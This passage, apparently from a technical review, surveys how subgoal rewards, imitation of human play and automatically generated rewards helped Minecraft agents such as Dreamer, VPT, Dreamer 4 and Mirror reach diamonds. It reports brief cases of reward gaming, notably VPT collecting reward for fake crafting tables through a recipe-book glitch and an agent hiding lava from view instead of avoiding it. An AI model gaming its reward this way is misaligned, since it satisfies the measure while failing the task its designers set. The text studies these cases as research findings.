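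The researchers revised the algorithm for the April 2024 version, which succeeded in all ten runs, and doubled the number of times it trained on each recorded step, from 16 to 32. If the chance of success had still been 60 percent per run, the probability of ten successes in a row would have been only 0.6 percent (0.6¹⁰). The improvement is therefore unlikely to be luck, although the researchers may have counted successes differently in the two versions. In the earlier one, they excluded diamonds from episodes in which the agent missed some of the other items. If the counts are comparable, the later version learned more from the same rewards, but the researchers changed too many things at once to tell which of them mattered.

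In the 2023 version, the agents also learned some things without a specific reward. Dreamer learned to collect the extra cobblestones that earn no points, and later in training it made fewer items that it didn't need. The 40 agents obtained 116 different items between them, nearly ten times the twelve that the designers had rewarded. They probably picked up some of these by accident, such as flowers and dirt, but they weren't limited to the rewarded items.

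Hafner and colleagues also mention that an agent can occasionally get a diamond by breaking a chest in a village, without making an iron pickaxe. This shortcut is similar to the shipwreck chest from the Hacker News thread, but this one exists in the version of the game that Dreamer played.

### Three years of competitions

Many other teams had already worked on nearly the same chain of items in the MineRL competitions. *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020) describes the first competition. An agent earned a reward the first time it obtained each item in the chain. Each item was worth about twice as much as the one before, except the diamond, which was worth four times as much. Teams could use a large set of human play recordings, but in the final round their agents could train for only 8 million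 game steps, less than a tenth of what Dreamer had.

More than 1,000 people registered for the 2019 competition, and the teams made 662 submissions. No agent in the final got a diamond, though the best team came within an item or two. Seven of the top nine teams used human recordings, and all nine reduced the number of actions available to the agent. The winner averaged 61.61 points. The ninth-place team, which used PPO without human recordings, averaged 7.87, less than an agent would get for collecting the first four items in every episode.

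The 2020 competition had the same limit of 8 million steps, and again no team obtained a diamond, as Guss, Milani and colleagues (2021) report in *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions*. The rewards ranged from 1 point for a log to 256 for an iron pickaxe and 1,024 for a diamond, and all twelve items together were worth 1,571. The organizers supplied several standard algorithms as a starting point, including Rainbow, which averaged 0.42 points. Any episode with a reward scores at least 1 point, so Rainbow scored zero in at least 58 percent of its episodes.

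In Hafner's experiment, Rainbow averaged about six items. It earned rewards for the same items there as in the competition, though the sizes of the rewards differed. But Hafner's version had more than twelve times as much play, faster block breaking, and 25 ready-made actions. In the competition, the organizers had disguised the actions as lists of numbers, and the baselines had to choose from a set of typical actions found by clustering. We can't separate the effects of these differences, but together they changed the result far more than switching from Rainbow to Dreamer did in Hafner's comparison.

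The competition's rising rewards, unlike Dreamer's equal points, favour agents that get close to a diamond over agents that reliably collect the early items. *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues, 2022) explains that the organizers intended this. Of the two agents described earlier, one makes an iron pickaxe in every episode and then stops, and the other either gets all twelve items or dies after the first eight. With equal points and no discounting, the second agent has to find a diamond in more than 75 percent of its episodes to earn the higher average. With the competition's points, 31 percent is enough.

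The series produced its first diamonds in 2021, in a new track that lifted the limits on training and let teams hand-write as much of the agent's behaviour as they liked. The winning team, WinOrGoHome, used PPO and obtained 21 diamonds in 100 episodes. PPO had averaged five items and no diamonds in Hafner's comparison, but WinOrGoHome gave it much more help by designing 20 useful actions, blocking some of them when they made no sense, and writing a more elaborate reward. Its agent also trained on the equivalent of 2.5 billion steps, 25 times as many as in Hafner's comparison.

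The runner-up, team X3, came closer to giving its agent the solution. It wrote rules for every stage except chopping trees, which the agent learned. It also wrote combined actions, such as attacking until the inventory changes, and a colour detector to recognize certain blocks. The agent made an iron pickaxe in 70 percent of its episodes and found a diamond in 10 percent, so only about one in seven iron pickaxes led to a diamond, even though people had written the instructions for finding one. Episodes in the competition lasted 15 minutes, half as long as Dreamer's, which left less time to dig. Still, getting from an iron pickaxe to a diamond is clearly hard, and a reward for finding the diamond doesn't make the digging easier.

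Teams in the main research track were still limited to 8 million steps and could not write behaviour or rewards by hand. Kanervisto and colleagues report a best score of 76.97. The previous year's best valid score was 39.55, after the organizers disqualified the winner, whose agent had scored 72.51. X3 won this track using one policy to choose between subtasks and others that learned to carry them out, partly from human recordings. The rewards had not changed since 2020, so the improvement came from the methods.

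### What a reward for the diamond alone would look like to Dreamer

Neither version of Hafner and colleagues' preprint reports a run in which only the diamond earned a reward, so these experiments don't measure how much the subgoal rewards for the other eleven items contributed. But Dreamer's settings give good reason to expect it to fail without them.

One reason is the discount of 0.997 per step. A reward loses half its value every 231 steps, or about 11.5 seconds of play.

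| Distance to a reward of 1 point | Time at 20 steps per second | Value now |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 5 seconds | 0.74 |
| 1,000 steps | 50 seconds | 0.05 |
| 2,000 steps | 1 minute 40 seconds | 0.0025 |
| 10,000 steps | 8 minutes 20 seconds | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 24,000 steps | 20 minutes | 5 × 10⁻³² |

In the last row, the diamond is as far away as it would be for an experienced player starting an episode, and its reward is worth practically nothing. If twelve rewards were spread evenly over the same 20 minutes, the next one would never be more than 2,000 steps away and would always be worth at least 0.0025 points, which is still small but about 10²⁸ times as much as the distant diamond reward. In practice, the early items come sooner, and fast block breaking shortens the route.

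The bonus for varied actions sets a rough threshold for how small a reward can be before the actor ignores it. Hafner and colleagues give this bonus a weight η of 0.0003. If the actor weighs the return against the bonus in a single state, its best compromise is to choose each action a with a probability proportional to

exp(A(a)/η),

where A(a) is the advantage of the action, meaning how much more return it brings than the average action. Dreamer scales down large returns but leaves small ones as they are, so the formula applies directly to a distant diamond. At 2,700 steps from the diamond, the reward is worth about 0.0003. Even an action that made the difference between certainly getting the diamond and certainly missing it would then be only e, or 2.7, times as likely as an action with no effect. At 10,000 steps, it would be more likely by a factor of 1.0000000003. The actor would behave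 almost exactly as if there were no reward, and most single actions make far less difference than this.

A designer could fix this problem by changing the discount, as OpenAI did for its win-only Dota 2 agents. With a discount of 0.9999, a diamond 24,000 steps away would keep about 9 percent of its value. But no discount helps an agent that has never found a diamond, because its experience contains no reward to pass back to earlier steps.

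Dreamer is poor at finding distant rewards on its own. Hafner and colleagues also tested it on BSuite, a collection of small tasks that measure separate abilities on a scale from 0 to 1. In one task, Deep Sea, the agent chooses between two actions at each step and gets a reward only if every choice is right, much like the combination lock. Dreamer scored 0.00 on it. Bootstrapped DQN, which trains several value functions and explores by following one at a time, scored 1.00.

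| Ability | PPO | Bootstrapped DQN | Dreamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| Credit assignment | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Generalization | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Memory | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.62 |

These scores suggest that Dreamer's lead over PPO in Minecraft didn't come from better exploration. Both explore mainly by varying their actions at random, and both failed almost completely in that category. Dreamer was no better at credit assignment either. Its advantages in memory and generalization may have mattered more, since every Minecraft episode takes place in a new world and much of the surroundings is out of view. However, small tests are only a rough guide to performance in a large game.

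This is probably the best support for the critics in Hafner and colleagues' results. With a point for each item, Dreamer could learn a long sequence of skills that PPO, IMPALA and Rainbow learned less well, but it had no effective way to look for a reward that random actions would hardly ever reach. Without the earlier rewards, the easiest diamond for it to get might well be in a village chest. If it broke such a chest by chance, the reward would encourage it to look for more chests, but not to make a pickaxe.

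## Minecraft rewards with and without learning from human play

Imitating people first can help an agent find distant rewards, because its trials then resemble what a player would do. OpenAI took this approach with VPT, an agent trained on videos of human play. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) compares several versions of the agent that were given the same rewards but different starting points. The comparison shows how much a detailed list of rewarded items helps an agent with and without experience of human play.

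### Imitating players from videos

The web has plenty of Minecraft videos, but they don't show which keys the player pressed. So Baker and colleagues paid people to play while software recorded their keypresses and mouse movements. They used about 2,000 hours of these recordings to train a network that infers each action from the frames before and after it. Inferring an action this way is much easier than deciding what to do next, because the later frames show what the action led to. The network got 90.6 percent of keypresses right on recordings it hadn't trained on. The researchers then used the network to label the actions in about 70,000 hours of web video.

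A second network, the foundation model, learned to predict these actions from past frames alone, by imitation and without rewards. In hour-long sessions, it chopped trees and made planks but no tools. It averaged 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. The researchers also trained a copy further on videos of the start of a new game, which they found with search phrases such as "let's play episode 1". This early-game model made 2.5 times as many crafting tables but didn't do anything new.

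### A reward built backward from the goal

The task was to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, one step beyond finding a diamond. Baker and colleagues wrote the reward by working backward through the technology tree, which shows the items a player needs to get each other item. They started with the diamond pickaxe, added the three diamonds and two sticks it is made of, then the iron pickaxe that a player needs to mine diamonds, and so on down to logs. They also added coal, torches and a few spare logs, which they expected to be useful.

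The reward function groups items into four tiers. Wooden and stone items have a base reward of 1, items that require coal 2, iron items 4 and diamond items 8. It divides the base reward by the quantity a player would typically gather, so that the agent won't keep making planks when it should be making a crafting table.

| Item | Reward for each | Number rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 1/8 | 8 |
| Crafting table | 1 | 1 |
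| Cobblestone | 1/11 | 11 |
| Iron ore | 4/3 | 3 |
| Iron pickaxe | 4 | 1 |
| Diamond | 8/3 | No limit |
| Diamond pickaxe | 8 | No limit |

VPT's reward contains more human knowledge than Dreamer's. For example, VPT earned a fraction of a point for each of the eleven cobblestones it needed, not just for the first. On the way to its first diamond pickaxe, it could earn rewards for up to 91 items, compared with Dreamer's 12. Everything up to the iron pickaxe is worth 24 points in total, the three diamonds are together worth 8, and the diamond pickaxe is worth another 8.

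Some of that knowledge was of little use. The trained agent rarely collected the spare logs, placed the torches or burned the coal. Baker and colleagues explain that they based the reward on what people would expect to need, not on how a trained agent behaves.

### The same reward from different starting points

| Starting point | What the agent learned with the rewards |
|---|---|
| Random behaviour | A few sticks, but never logs reliably |
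| Foundation model | Everything up to iron ore and furnaces, but not smelting iron |
| Early-game model | Iron pickaxes in over 80% of episodes, diamonds in almost 20%, diamond pickaxes in 2.5% |
| Early-game model, free to drift from human play | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

The agent that started from random behaviour earned almost nothing. It sometimes got sticks by breaking leaves, which is easy but inefficient. According to Baker and colleagues, getting one log takes 60 attack actions in a row, even when the player already faces the tree. That is fewer than Dreamer's designers assumed, but an agent that attacks half the time at random would manage it about once in 10¹⁸ attempts. The rewards for 91 objects therefore barely helped the agent, because it couldn't get the first one.

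Imitation alone wasn't enough either. Before it received rewards, the early-game model got no further than crafting tables. With rewards, it learned to make iron tools and find diamonds. The rewards must have helped a great deal, but only because the agent already played enough like a human to earn some of them.

Human players with the same goal made an iron pickaxe in 57 percent of episodes, found diamonds in 15 percent and made a diamond pickaxe in 12 percent. Both people and the agent found diamonds in about one in four of the episodes where they made an iron pickaxe. But people went on to make a diamond pickaxe in about four in five of the episodes where they found diamonds, while the agent did so in about one in eight. A diamond pickaxe requires three diamonds, so finding one isn't enough.

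Each of these results comes from one training run because the experiments needed so much computing power: the main ones took about six days on 80 GPUs and more than 56,000 CPUs. Luck is unlikely to explain the difference between an agent that can't collect logs and one that finds diamonds. It could more easily explain a smaller difference in the preliminary experiments, where the researchers compared the early-game model with one that had imitated people building houses. The house-building model could already make stone tools and learned faster at first, but the early-game model overtook it after 800,000 episodes.

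### How imitation helps between rewards

Reinforcement learning can destroy skills an agent learned by imitation. The early-game model was trained on footage of players making pickaxes, but it had never made one itself, so this skill hadn't earned any reward yet. As training adjusts the network to chop trees more reliably, it can overwrite what the network learned about pickaxes before the agent is rewarded for making one. Baker and colleagues call this catastrophic forgetting.

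To prevent it, they penalized the agent for drifting away from its original policy. The penalty in each state is

ρ Σ π₀(a) log[π₀(a)/π(a)],

where the sum runs over all actions a, π₀ is the policy before reinforcement learning, π is the current policy, and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum is zero if the two policies are the same and grows as they diverge. The researchers started with ρ at 0.2 and reduced it by 0.05 percent after each round of training. After about 4,000 rounds it was down to about 0.03, so the agent could increasingly depart from human play where that earned more.

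This penalty replaced the usual bonus for varied actions, which Dreamer also used. When an agent hasn't learned which action is better, the bonus makes it act at random, while the penalty makes it do what a human player would probably do. The penalty therefore affects behaviour mainly between rewards, where the reward gives no guidance.

Without the penalty, the agent learned only the four items that the early-game model could already make. The penalty wasn't the only difference, though, because the researchers also had to lower the learning rate. At the normal rate, this agent didn't even learn to collect logs. The researchers tried five learning rates and reported the best, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the result.

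### Sparse, deceptive and open to a glitch

Baker and colleagues call their reward sparse, even though it covers many objects. People often take more than 10,000 actions to find a diamond after making an iron pickaxe, and the agent earns nothing for digging in the right place. With the researchers' discount factor of 0.999, a reward 10,000 steps away is worth less than 0.005 percent of its full value.

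They also call the reward deceptive in some cases, because the fastest way to earn one reward can make the next one harder to get. Once the agent has a wooden pickaxe, the fastest way to get cobblestone is to dig straight down and leave the crafting table behind. But the agent needs a crafting table again to make the stone pickaxe. It does better to spend a few seconds picking up the table first, which delays the cobblestone reward. The agent has to learn to accept that delay, even though the list rewards both items.

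The trained agent does not always choose the item with the highest reward. In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) gave VPT an iron pickaxe and placed the agent in front of a tree and a block of diamond ore. The reward for the diamond was about 21 times the reward for a log. The agent chopped the tree on the first attempt and mined the diamond on the second. Two attempts prove very little, and the researchers present them as an anecdote. The agent normally starts every episode by chopping a tree, so habit would explain the first choice better than the rewards do.

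A more serious problem came from a glitch in the recipe book, a menu from which players choose what to craft. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of stories about unexpected AI behaviour, describes how VPT exploited it. If a player clicks on an item and closes the inventory before the ingredients have moved into place, the item can appear in the inventory even though the player hasn't made it. The player can't use the item, but the reward function counted it as obtained. VPT learned to collect the reward for a crafting table this way, which left it without a working table on which to make a pickaxe.

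Sutton and Barto warn about this danger, in which an agent achieves the subgoal but misses the goal. Rewarding each item only once doesn't prevent it, since even the first copy can be fake. The agent that started from the early-game model avoided this problem. According to Dharna and colleagues, the researchers suspected that this model had a stronger habit of crafting properly because it had trained on so many examples of players doing so. Once an agent regularly makes working tools, it has a good reason to avoid the glitch, because it loses all the later rewards if it makes a fake table.

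The two papers differ on how much damage the glitch did, although Jeff Clune is an author of both. The 2026 paper calls it the suspected main reason the agent that started from the foundation model never learned the prerequisites for a pickaxe. The 2022 paper reports that this agent learned everything up to iron ore and furnaces, which includes wooden and stone pickaxes. It says the agent failed to smelt iron because the foundation model was too unlikely to try smelting, even with the right materials. A fake furnace could partly reconcile the two accounts, since the agent would earn the furnace reward but couldn't smelt anything in it, though neither paper reports that this happened.

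### Why Dreamer could start from nothing

Dreamer found diamonds after starting from random initialization, whereas VPT learned almost nothing that way. Dreamer did not need the human data that VPT required, as Hafner and colleagues stress, but the two agents played with very different controls.

| | VPT | Dreamer |
|---|---|---|
| Crafting | Navigating menus and dragging items with a mouse | One command per item |
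| Choice of actions | Thousands of key combinations and 121 mouse movements | 25 actions |
| Breaking wood | 60 attack actions in a row | Faster |
| What the agent sees | An image of 128 by 128 pixels | An image of 64 by 64 pixels, plus item counts and health |
| Human play | About 2,000 hours of recordings and 70,000 hours of web video | None |
| Practice with rewards | About 200,000 hours | About 1,400 hours |

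PPO's results suggest that the controls matter more than the algorithm. With Dreamer's controls, PPO averaged about five items from a random start. VPT used a refined version of PPO and offered rewards for far more objects, but its agent never learned to collect logs reliably from a random start. Dreamer's better algorithm explains why it got further than PPO, but not why PPO could make progress from a random start.

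The simple controls also removed the recipe book, which eliminated the glitch. Neither team reports running its agent with the other's controls, so Dreamer's algorithm might be able to learn from scratch with a mouse and keyboard. But it would still have to get its first log through random exploration, and its exploration method is no more sophisticated than PPO's.

An interface can handle even more of the task. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) describes language-model agents that play by writing programs. They finished the game about 27 hours after writing their first program.

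### Dreamer 4 and its written plan

The next version of Dreamer had to use the mouse and keyboard, and its designers didn't let it practise in the game at all. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of the recordings that OpenAI had collected from its paid players. Training had three phases:

1. A world model learned to predict the next video frames from past frames and actions.
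2. The agent learned to imitate the players and to predict rewards from the recordings.
3. The agent practised inside the world model, where it used the predicted rewards to improve on what it had imitated.

For Dreamer 4, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap defined 20 separate tasks, each with its own reward, instead of one combined reward for a list of items. Twelve correspond to the items on the earlier Dreamer's list. The other eight are mining coal and various uses of equipment, such as placing a crafting table, opening a furnace or using a stone pickaxe. The recordings include a log of game events that shows when a player completed each task, so nobody had to label the videos by hand. The agent receives a label for its current task and tries to earn only that task's reward.

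During testing, the labels follow a fixed sequence of 25 entries. It begins with mining ten logs, crafting twenty planks, and making and placing a crafting table, and ends with mining diamonds. This sequence gives the agent an order of steps, which the twelve rewards in the earlier Dreamer did not. It also deals with the crafting table problem that Baker and colleagues described, because the agent gets three separate instructions to make a new table and never has to learn to take the old one along.

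The sequence still leaves out how to carry out each step. For example, the agent must place a furnace and find fuel to make iron ingots, but the sequence has no entry for either.

The researchers ran 1,000 hour-long episodes for each version of the agent. Three of these versions use the same kind of world model, so comparing them shows how much the labels and the rewards contributed.

| Item | Imitation without task labels | Imitation with task labels | Labels and practice with rewards (Dreamer 4) |
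|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden pickaxe | 77.3% | 97.3% | 96.6% |
| Stone pickaxe | 38.4% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Iron ingot | 1.2% | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.1% | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

The labels made the biggest difference. The agent made an iron pickaxe in 169 of 1,000 episodes with them and in about one without them, when it could only do what players in the recordings tended to do next. This is good evidence for the critics' view that a list of steps can contain much of the solution when the agent gets the list as instructions. It is much weaker evidence about a list that only determines when the agent earns a point.

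Practice with rewards made no real difference to the early tools, which the agent could already make, but it helped more and more with later items. The agent found diamonds in seven episodes, all in the group with practice. If practice had no effect on the chance of finding a diamond, the probability of all seven falling in that group would be less than 1 percent.

As in VPT, a penalty kept Dreamer 4 close to human play while it practised. VPT found diamonds far more often, in almost 20 percent of its ten-minute episodes, but it had about 200,000 hours of practice in the real game. Dreamer 4 had to practise in its world model, which has a context of only 9.6 seconds and makes errors in the inventory.

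### Keeping the subgoals and dropping the rewards

A more recent agent, Mirror, shows that subgoals can help without any rewards. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mirror splits the work between two networks. One, the video planner, learned to predict what a player's screen would show next by training on almost 3,000 hours of human play, without keypress data. The other starts from scratch and has to learn which actions would produce the planned frames.

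Mirror tries an action and learns, without using a reward, that the action led to whatever happened on the screen. Even a failed attempt is therefore a correct example of what an action does. If the agent gets stuck, for example in front of a block it can't yet mine, the planner keeps proposing the same next frame. Random variation in the actions eventually leads to that frame, and the agent can then learn how to produce it. The plan brings the agent back to the point where it is stuck, much as a subgoal reward would, so it doesn't have to find the whole sequence of actions by chance.

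After about 140 hours of play with a mouse and keyboard, Mirror made a stone pickaxe in 72.7 percent of its episodes and an iron pickaxe in 15.6 percent, but found no diamonds. After the same amount of play, the earlier Dreamer made an iron pickaxe in only 1.7 percent of episodes, even though it received rewards and had easier controls. Mirror's episodes were twice as long and continued after the player died, but Ryu and colleagues report that Mirror kept a large lead under Dreamer's rules.

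When the researchers trained the second network on recorded human actions instead, Mirror found diamonds in 5.5 percent of episodes, compared with 0.7 percent for Dreamer 4. They tested Mirror in only 128 episodes, so its rate is based on seven successes, the same number as Dreamer 4's. The two agents also used different rules for moving from one subgoal to the next, because the Dreamer 4 paper doesn't explain when its agent moves on.

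Mirror relies on human knowledge about the steps. Ryu and colleagues trained the planner on sections of human play paired with a text description of the current subgoal, and they wrote rules that choose the next subgoal based on the player's inventory, health and open menus. Without subgoals, the planner could handle some tasks of three to five minutes, such as finding a cave, but not the hour-long search for a diamond. The researchers expect that models trained on both images and language will eventually choose the subgoals. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap likewise list automatic goal discovery as future work for Dreamer 4.

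## Subgoal rewards that no person wrote for the task

Dreamer 4 and Mirror both relied on subgoals that people had chosen for the diamond task. Replacing those subgoals with a general method is one way to test how much the agent needs people to choose them. If an agent gets just as far with a rule that contains nothing about diamonds, the designers' list may have saved time, but the agent didn't need designers to provide the information in it. If the general method works only with recordings, videos or text about the game, the agent does need knowledge of the game, but can get that knowledge from those sources instead of from a designer.

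A hand-written list of subgoals comes with code that detects when the agent has reached one. The list may also be in order, as Dreamer 4's was. A general method may replace only some of these parts.

### A reward for anything new

*Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) gave a Minecraft agent 107 items to learn instead of twelve. The list includes the tools and materials that lead to a diamond, but also signs, doors, minecarts and golden helmets. A program assigns one item at a time, and the agent earns 1 point if it obtains that item within five minutes. An item counted as learned if the agent obtained it in more than 5 percent of attempts.

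With items requested at random and no other reward, the agent learned to obtain 17 items, all of them available on the surface. The researchers then added a novelty bonus, a reward for reaching something new. The agent earned it the first few times it obtained any of the 107 items in an episode, whether or not the program had requested that item, and each further copy earned half as much as the one before. With the bonus, the agent learned to obtain 43 items, including stone tools and a few iron items.

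This bonus also encouraged the agent to waste time. When the goal was a difficult item, the agent could earn more by gathering dirt and saplings again. So the researchers limited the bonus to items that the agent obtained in less than 10 percent of attempts when they were the goal. An item lost its bonus once the agent learned to get it, and regained the bonus if the agent forgot how. Since easy items no longer distracted the agent, the researchers could also make the bonus ten times larger.

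| Training method | Items learned, out of 107 |
|---|---|
| Reward for the requested item only | 17 |
| Plus a bonus for every new item | 43 |
| Plus a bonus only for items not yet learned | 70 |
| The same, with items requested by learning progress | 82 |

The method in the last row changes which items the program assigns. If it assigns them at random, the agent spends most of its practice on items that it can already get or has no chance of getting. Assigning items with a medium success rate doesn't reliably solve this. For example, if only a fifth of worlds start the player in a jungle, even a perfect agent will get jungle planks only 20 percent of the time, so the item will always look partly learned.

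Kanitscheider and colleagues therefore measured learning progress, the recent change in the success rate for each item. They kept two running averages of the success rate, p and q, with q lagging behind p, and calculated

learning progress = |f(p) − f(q)|, where f(p) = 0.9p / (0.1 + 0.8p).

The function f gives more weight to changes at low success rates. Learning progress is 0.19 if p is 20 percent and q is 10 percent, but only 0.02 if they are 70 and 60 percent. The program then mostly sets the items with the highest learning progress as goals.

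Because the formula uses only the size of the change, not its direction, the program also returns to items that the agent is forgetting. A version that counted only improvements reached 79 items at times, but kept losing and relearning many of them. For example, when the agent got better at finding saplings, the program set saplings as the goal more often, so the agent spent more time on the surface and forgot how to get things underground.

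A few of the 82 items require diamonds, and the agent learned to get those items without recordings of human play. So nobody had to pick out the twelve items that matter for a diamond or put them in order. The random subgoals in Okudo and Yamada's robot task suggested that such a choice can carry useful information. Here, the agent was instead rewarded for items on a much longer list, and items it had mastered were dropped.

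Training took about 50,000 rounds, though, or roughly 48,000 hours of play, over 30 times as much as Dreamer had. Each result comes from a single run, because one run took 21 days on 32 GPUs. The researchers say that runs differed little, but they published the study as unfinished work.

### Someone decides what counts as new

Kanitscheider and colleagues still made some important choices. They decided that items, rather than places or views, would count as new, and they chose 107 of the game's more than 400 items. They don't seem to have needed to choose carefully, since their original list included six more items that turned out to be impossible to obtain.

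The action interface probably helped more. The agent had single commands for crafting, and the program blocked any command that wouldn't work at that moment, so an agent that happened to be carrying the right ingredients had a good chance of making the item by picking a command at random. The agent also had an attack command that lasted long enough to break a block, and half the time it kept its inventory from the previous episode.

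A novelty bonus doesn't need a list of items, but without one it may reward the wrong things. Random network distillation, a common method, trains one network to predict the output of a second network with fixed random weights. It rewards the agent for reaching states where the prediction is poor, since those are usually unfamiliar. Wang and colleagues tested it on small grids where the agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. On an 8-by-8 grid, agents with the bonus succeeded in less than 1 percent of episodes at all three bonus sizes, compared with 2.3 percent for agents without shaping and 100 percent for agents with bonuses that a person wrote.

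On a 5-by-5 grid, agents with the smallest bonus succeeded in every episode, but agents without it also succeeded 99.8 percent of the time. A bonus ten times larger reduced the success rate to about 15 percent. The comparison with the Minecraft agent is rough because these agents had far less training, but it suggests that defining novelty by items already builds in useful knowledge. In Minecraft, a new item often lets the agent obtain further items, which a new view of a wall does not.

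### Subgoals from recordings of successful players

Subgoals can also come from the play of people who have already finished the task. *Align-RUDDER* (Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues, 2020) rewarded its Minecraft agent only for the diamond, then moved that reward to earlier steps. The idea is that a good player's chance of success rises mainly at a few moments. If a treasure is behind a locked door, the chance rises when the player picks up the key and again when the player opens the door. Giving the reward at those moments removes most of the delay between a useful action and its reward.

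To find such moments, an earlier method trained a neural network to predict the final reward, which takes many successful episodes. Align-RUDDER instead uses sequence alignment, a technique that biologists use to find the parts that related proteins have in common:

1. A program groups the changes between one game state and the next. It discards very common changes and merges rare ones, which leaves 19 kinds of event. They turn out to be changes in the inventory, such as getting a log.
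2. It assigns a score for matching each kind of event between two recordings. Rare events score higher.
3. It lines up the ten shortest recordings that ended with a diamond, leaving gaps where one player did something the others didn't.
4. It works out which events typically occur at each point in the shared sequence.
5. As the agent plays, the program compares the agent's events so far with the shared sequence. The agent's reward is the increase in the matching score.

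The reward for a step is C(Sₜ − Sₜ₋₁), where S is the matching score and C scales it to the size of the original reward. A correction at the end of the episode makes the total equal to the task's original reward, so an agent that follows the sequence but never finds a diamond ends with a total of zero. As in potential-based shaping, the intermediate scores cancel out, so the best policies stay the same even if the alignment is poor.

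In Minecraft, Patil and colleagues also used the alignment to cut the task into 31 parts. They trained a separate agent for each part, first by imitation and then with PPO. They trained a main agent as well, which began by running the 31 agents in the order of the recordings. This gives the learner more than Dreamer's list does, because it includes an order for the parts and examples of how to do each one.

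The agent found a diamond in 0.1 percent of attempts, which corresponds to an average success rate of 80 percent on each of the 31 parts (0.8³¹ ≈ 0.001). It wasn't a competition entry, but it stayed within the 8-million-step limit of the 2019 and 2020 competitions, in which no team found a diamond. Agents could practice later parts by starting from replays of earlier successes instead of playing through the whole chain each time.

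The paper's claim that its agent needed "only ten demonstrations" applies only to the alignment. According to the appendix, the 31 agents imitated sections of all the recordings, and the set for the diamond task alone has 117, of which 67 ended with a diamond. In the grid tasks, the method clearly beat the alternatives with ten or fewer demonstrations. With 50 or 100, it was no longer significantly better than imitation followed by ordinary Q-learning.

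Alignment also works only if the players did roughly the same thing. A player who took a diamond from a village chest would share few events with one who dug for it. If no common sequence exists, the correction gives the agent the whole reward at the end, as it would get without alignment.

### Scoring play against a sentence

Narrated videos can provide rewards for many tasks at once. In *MINEDOJO*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) collected more than 730,000 narrated Minecraft videos. From these they took 640,000 16-second clips, each paired with what the narrator was saying at the time, and trained a model called MineCLIP to score true pairs higher than mismatched ones. During reinforcement learning, a person writes one instruction for the task, and the agent's reward depends on how well MineCLIP scores the match between its last 16 frames and that instruction.

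The researchers compared this reward with rewards people had engineered for each task using exact information from the game, which MineCLIP doesn't have. They also trained agents with only a reward for success, which the MineCLIP agents received too.

| Task | MineCLIP and success | Hand-engineered | Success only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5% | 62.8% | 0.0% |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5% | 48.3% | 0.3% |
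| Shear a sheep | 12.1% | 52.3% | 0.0% |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1% | 41.9% | 0.3% |
| Fight a spider | 80.5% | 87.5% | 47.8% |
| Fight a zombie | 47.3% | 49.8% | 8.8% |
| Fight a zombie pigman | 1.6% | 13.6% | 0.0% |
| Fight an enderman | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

MineCLIP did far better than a reward for success alone. The hand-engineered rewards did better than MineCLIP on six of the eight tasks, with an average success rate of 45 percent against 37 percent. Fan and colleagues consider the two comparable because the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.40). That conclusion is too strong, because with three runs per task and large differences between runs, the test could easily have missed a real gap. They also report that MineCLIP won on three tasks, but the third win, on fighting zombies, came from a simpler version of the model that never succeeded at hunting cows.

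The knowledge in MineCLIP clearly comes from the Minecraft videos. When the researchers instead used CLIP, the general model of images and text on which they had built MineCLIP, agents failed all eight tasks completely. Agents with only a success reward did much better on the spider task, succeeding 47.8 percent of the time. Fan and colleagues suspect that CLIP's scores misled the agents because Minecraft's animals look too different from real ones.

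These tasks are all short, and one sentence can describe each. For longer tasks, Fan and colleagues suggest having a language model write a list of steps and giving MineCLIP one step at a time. The language model would then choose the subgoals and their order, and MineCLIP would detect progress.

### A language model that revises its rewards

In *Auto MC-Reward*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) had the language model GPT-4 write the reward function itself as code. They used GPT-4 in three roles. A designer writes the code from a description of the task and the game, and a critic checks it for errors up to three times. After PPO has trained an agent with this reward, an analyst reads the last 32 steps of ten failed episodes and suggests what went wrong, and the designer revises the code.

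The researchers fixed the sizes of the rewards, so GPT-4 only had to choose their signs. The agent gets 1 point for success and loses 1 for a serious failure such as dying, and each step can add or subtract 0.1.

In one task, the agent starts deep underground with an iron pickaxe and has to find diamond ore. GPT-4's first reward encouraged movement, so the agent went back and forth in the same spot, like the bicycle that rode in circles. GPT-4 then rewarded the agent only for visiting new places. The agent kept dying in lava, so GPT-4 added a penalty for having lava in view. The agent learned to look up or down, which hid the lava but also kept the agent from exploring. After GPT-4 limited how far the agent could look up or down, the agent learned to turn away from lava and keep searching.

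All the agents in this comparison had first learned by imitation:

| Reward | Found diamond ore | Reached a tree | Reached a cow |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 38.9% | 2.5% | 22.4% |
| Success only | 0.5% | 4.3% | 12.6% |
| Curiosity (a novelty bonus) | 39.3% | 45.8% | 13.7% |
| MineCLIP | 40.5% | 65.6% | 44.9% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 45.2% | 73.4% | 56.3% |

GPT-4's rewards did best on all three tasks. MineCLIP was nearly as good at guiding the agent to a tree, but made little difference underground, where most views look alike. Training with the reward for success alone made the agent worse at the diamond search. It had found ore in 39 percent of episodes, but after this training it hardly ever moved far from where it started.

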